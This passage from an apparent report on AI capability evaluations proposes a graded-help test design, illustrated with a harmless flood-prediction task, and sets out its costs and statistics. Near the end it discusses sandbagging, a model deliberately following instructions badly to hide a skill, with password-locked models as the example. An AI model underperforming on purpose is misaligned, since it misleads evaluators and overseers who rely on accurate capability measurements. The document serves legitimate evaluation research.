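| The model acting alone | Whatever it can find with its own tools | Small if the test matches real conditions, and in either direction if it doesn't |

These entries mostly come from reasoning about what each user could do. Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss is the best direct test of the first case. In that study, training raised many biology scores but added little in cybersecurity. The result also shows why access to the weights doesn't guarantee a large gap, since a determined attacker may still get little from a model that lacks the skill to carry out the steps.

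Evaluators of a monitored service need to test the model both with and without its safeguards, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Tests without safeguards estimate the harm someone could cause with unrestricted access, and tests with them show how much the safeguards reduce that harm. Evaluators also need to test the model when it is given instructions for the task, since a harmful procedure might work only after a user has both got past the safeguards and supplied a method.

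Redwood Research distinguishes between what a person could get a model to do and what the model might do by itself. A model's score without help may be accurate for the second but much too low for the first. Existing measurements therefore don't establish that evaluations systematically underestimate dangerous capabilities as a whole.

### A test with graded help

Evaluators could measure the gap between unaided and aided scores by testing the same model at several levels of help. The SkillsBench flood task is a harmless example of how these levels might work.

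| Level | What the model receives | Help with the flood task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The goal, data and tools | Find the stations where the river is likely to flood |
| 1 | The name of the method | Use the Log-Pearson Type III distribution |
| 2 | An outline | Fit the distribution to past flows, calculate thresholds and compare the new data |
| 3 | A full procedure | The outline, with function calls and a check after each step |
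| 4 | A full procedure and a worked case | The procedure, with a solution for a different river |

Model A's score would jump at level 1 and then stay about the same, while Model B's would stay low throughout. A score that rose gradually from level 1 to level 4 would suggest that the model needed help with many of the steps, not just the choice of method.

Each score should come with an estimate of the information in the hint. For level 1, evaluators could list the plausible methods in advance and count the bits needed to choose one. For longer hints, they could use a fixed reference model to estimate how surprising the text is, given the task. Unusual wording could raise that estimate without adding useful information, so evaluators should also publish the hint's length and, where safe, the hint itself.

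The people who write the instructions should not see the final test cases. They could develop the method on a separate set, so that a model couldn't succeed only because the instructions contained details of a particular answer. A control with irrelevant text of the same length would show whether the extra text itself affected performance. Giving a weaker model the same instructions would help show how much of the success was due to the instructions.

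In a separate set of tests, evaluators would fine-tune copies of the model on 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 demonstrations. Improvement after one example would suggest that the model already had the skill, while improvement only after many would suggest that it learned the skill during fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning results vary, evaluators should repeat each training run at least three times. They should also score the answer format separately.

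With 20 tasks, five levels of instructions and 20 runs per task at each level, the prompt tests would take 2,000 runs. A control with irrelevant text would add 400. With three training runs for each number of demonstrations and five attempts per task, the fine-tuning tests would add 1,500. The total would be 3,900 runs, about half as many as in the first version of SkillsBench.

The cost would depend mostly on the length of the tasks. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result in OpenAI's October release cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. At those prices, 3,900 runs would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million. With shorter tasks that cost $10 a run, the total would be $39,000. These figures exclude fine-tuning, the weaker model and the experts' time. If writing and checking the instructions took 40 hours per task, 20 tasks would take 800 hours.

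Evaluators could do the expert work before they received a model and reuse it for later models. They could also test levels 0 and 3 first. If a model failed almost every run even with the full procedure, testing the intermediate hints would usually waste money. If it did much better at level 3 than at level 0, evaluators could test the intermediate levels to find out how little help was enough.

With 400 runs at each level, the average score on those 20 tasks would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Uncertainty about scores on other tasks would be larger, because the 20 tasks may not represent the whole field. Adding tasks would usually help more than repeating the same ones, but each new task would need its own expert instructions.

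The results would also go out of date as people found better prompts, tools and training methods. Evaluators could keep access to earlier versions of a model and repeat a sample of the tests every few months. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests that elicitation experiments may be a cheap way to forecast future capabilities. Evaluators could check this by testing whether a model's score with an outline predicts its successor's unaided score.

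Graded help still depends on the model trying to succeed. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do unless the model cooperates. A model hiding a skill could deliberately follow clear instructions badly and produce the same flat curve as model B. Fine-tuning might reveal the skill, as it often did with password-locked models, but a failed attempt would not prove that the skill was absent.

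Writing out a complete method for a dangerous task also creates a security risk, because it could help an attacker. Evaluators would have to restrict who could read the instructions and the successful attempts, and protect any models they had fine-tuned. For the most dangerous procedures, they might have to test models on a harmless task with similar steps, and find other evidence that success on it predicts success on the real one.
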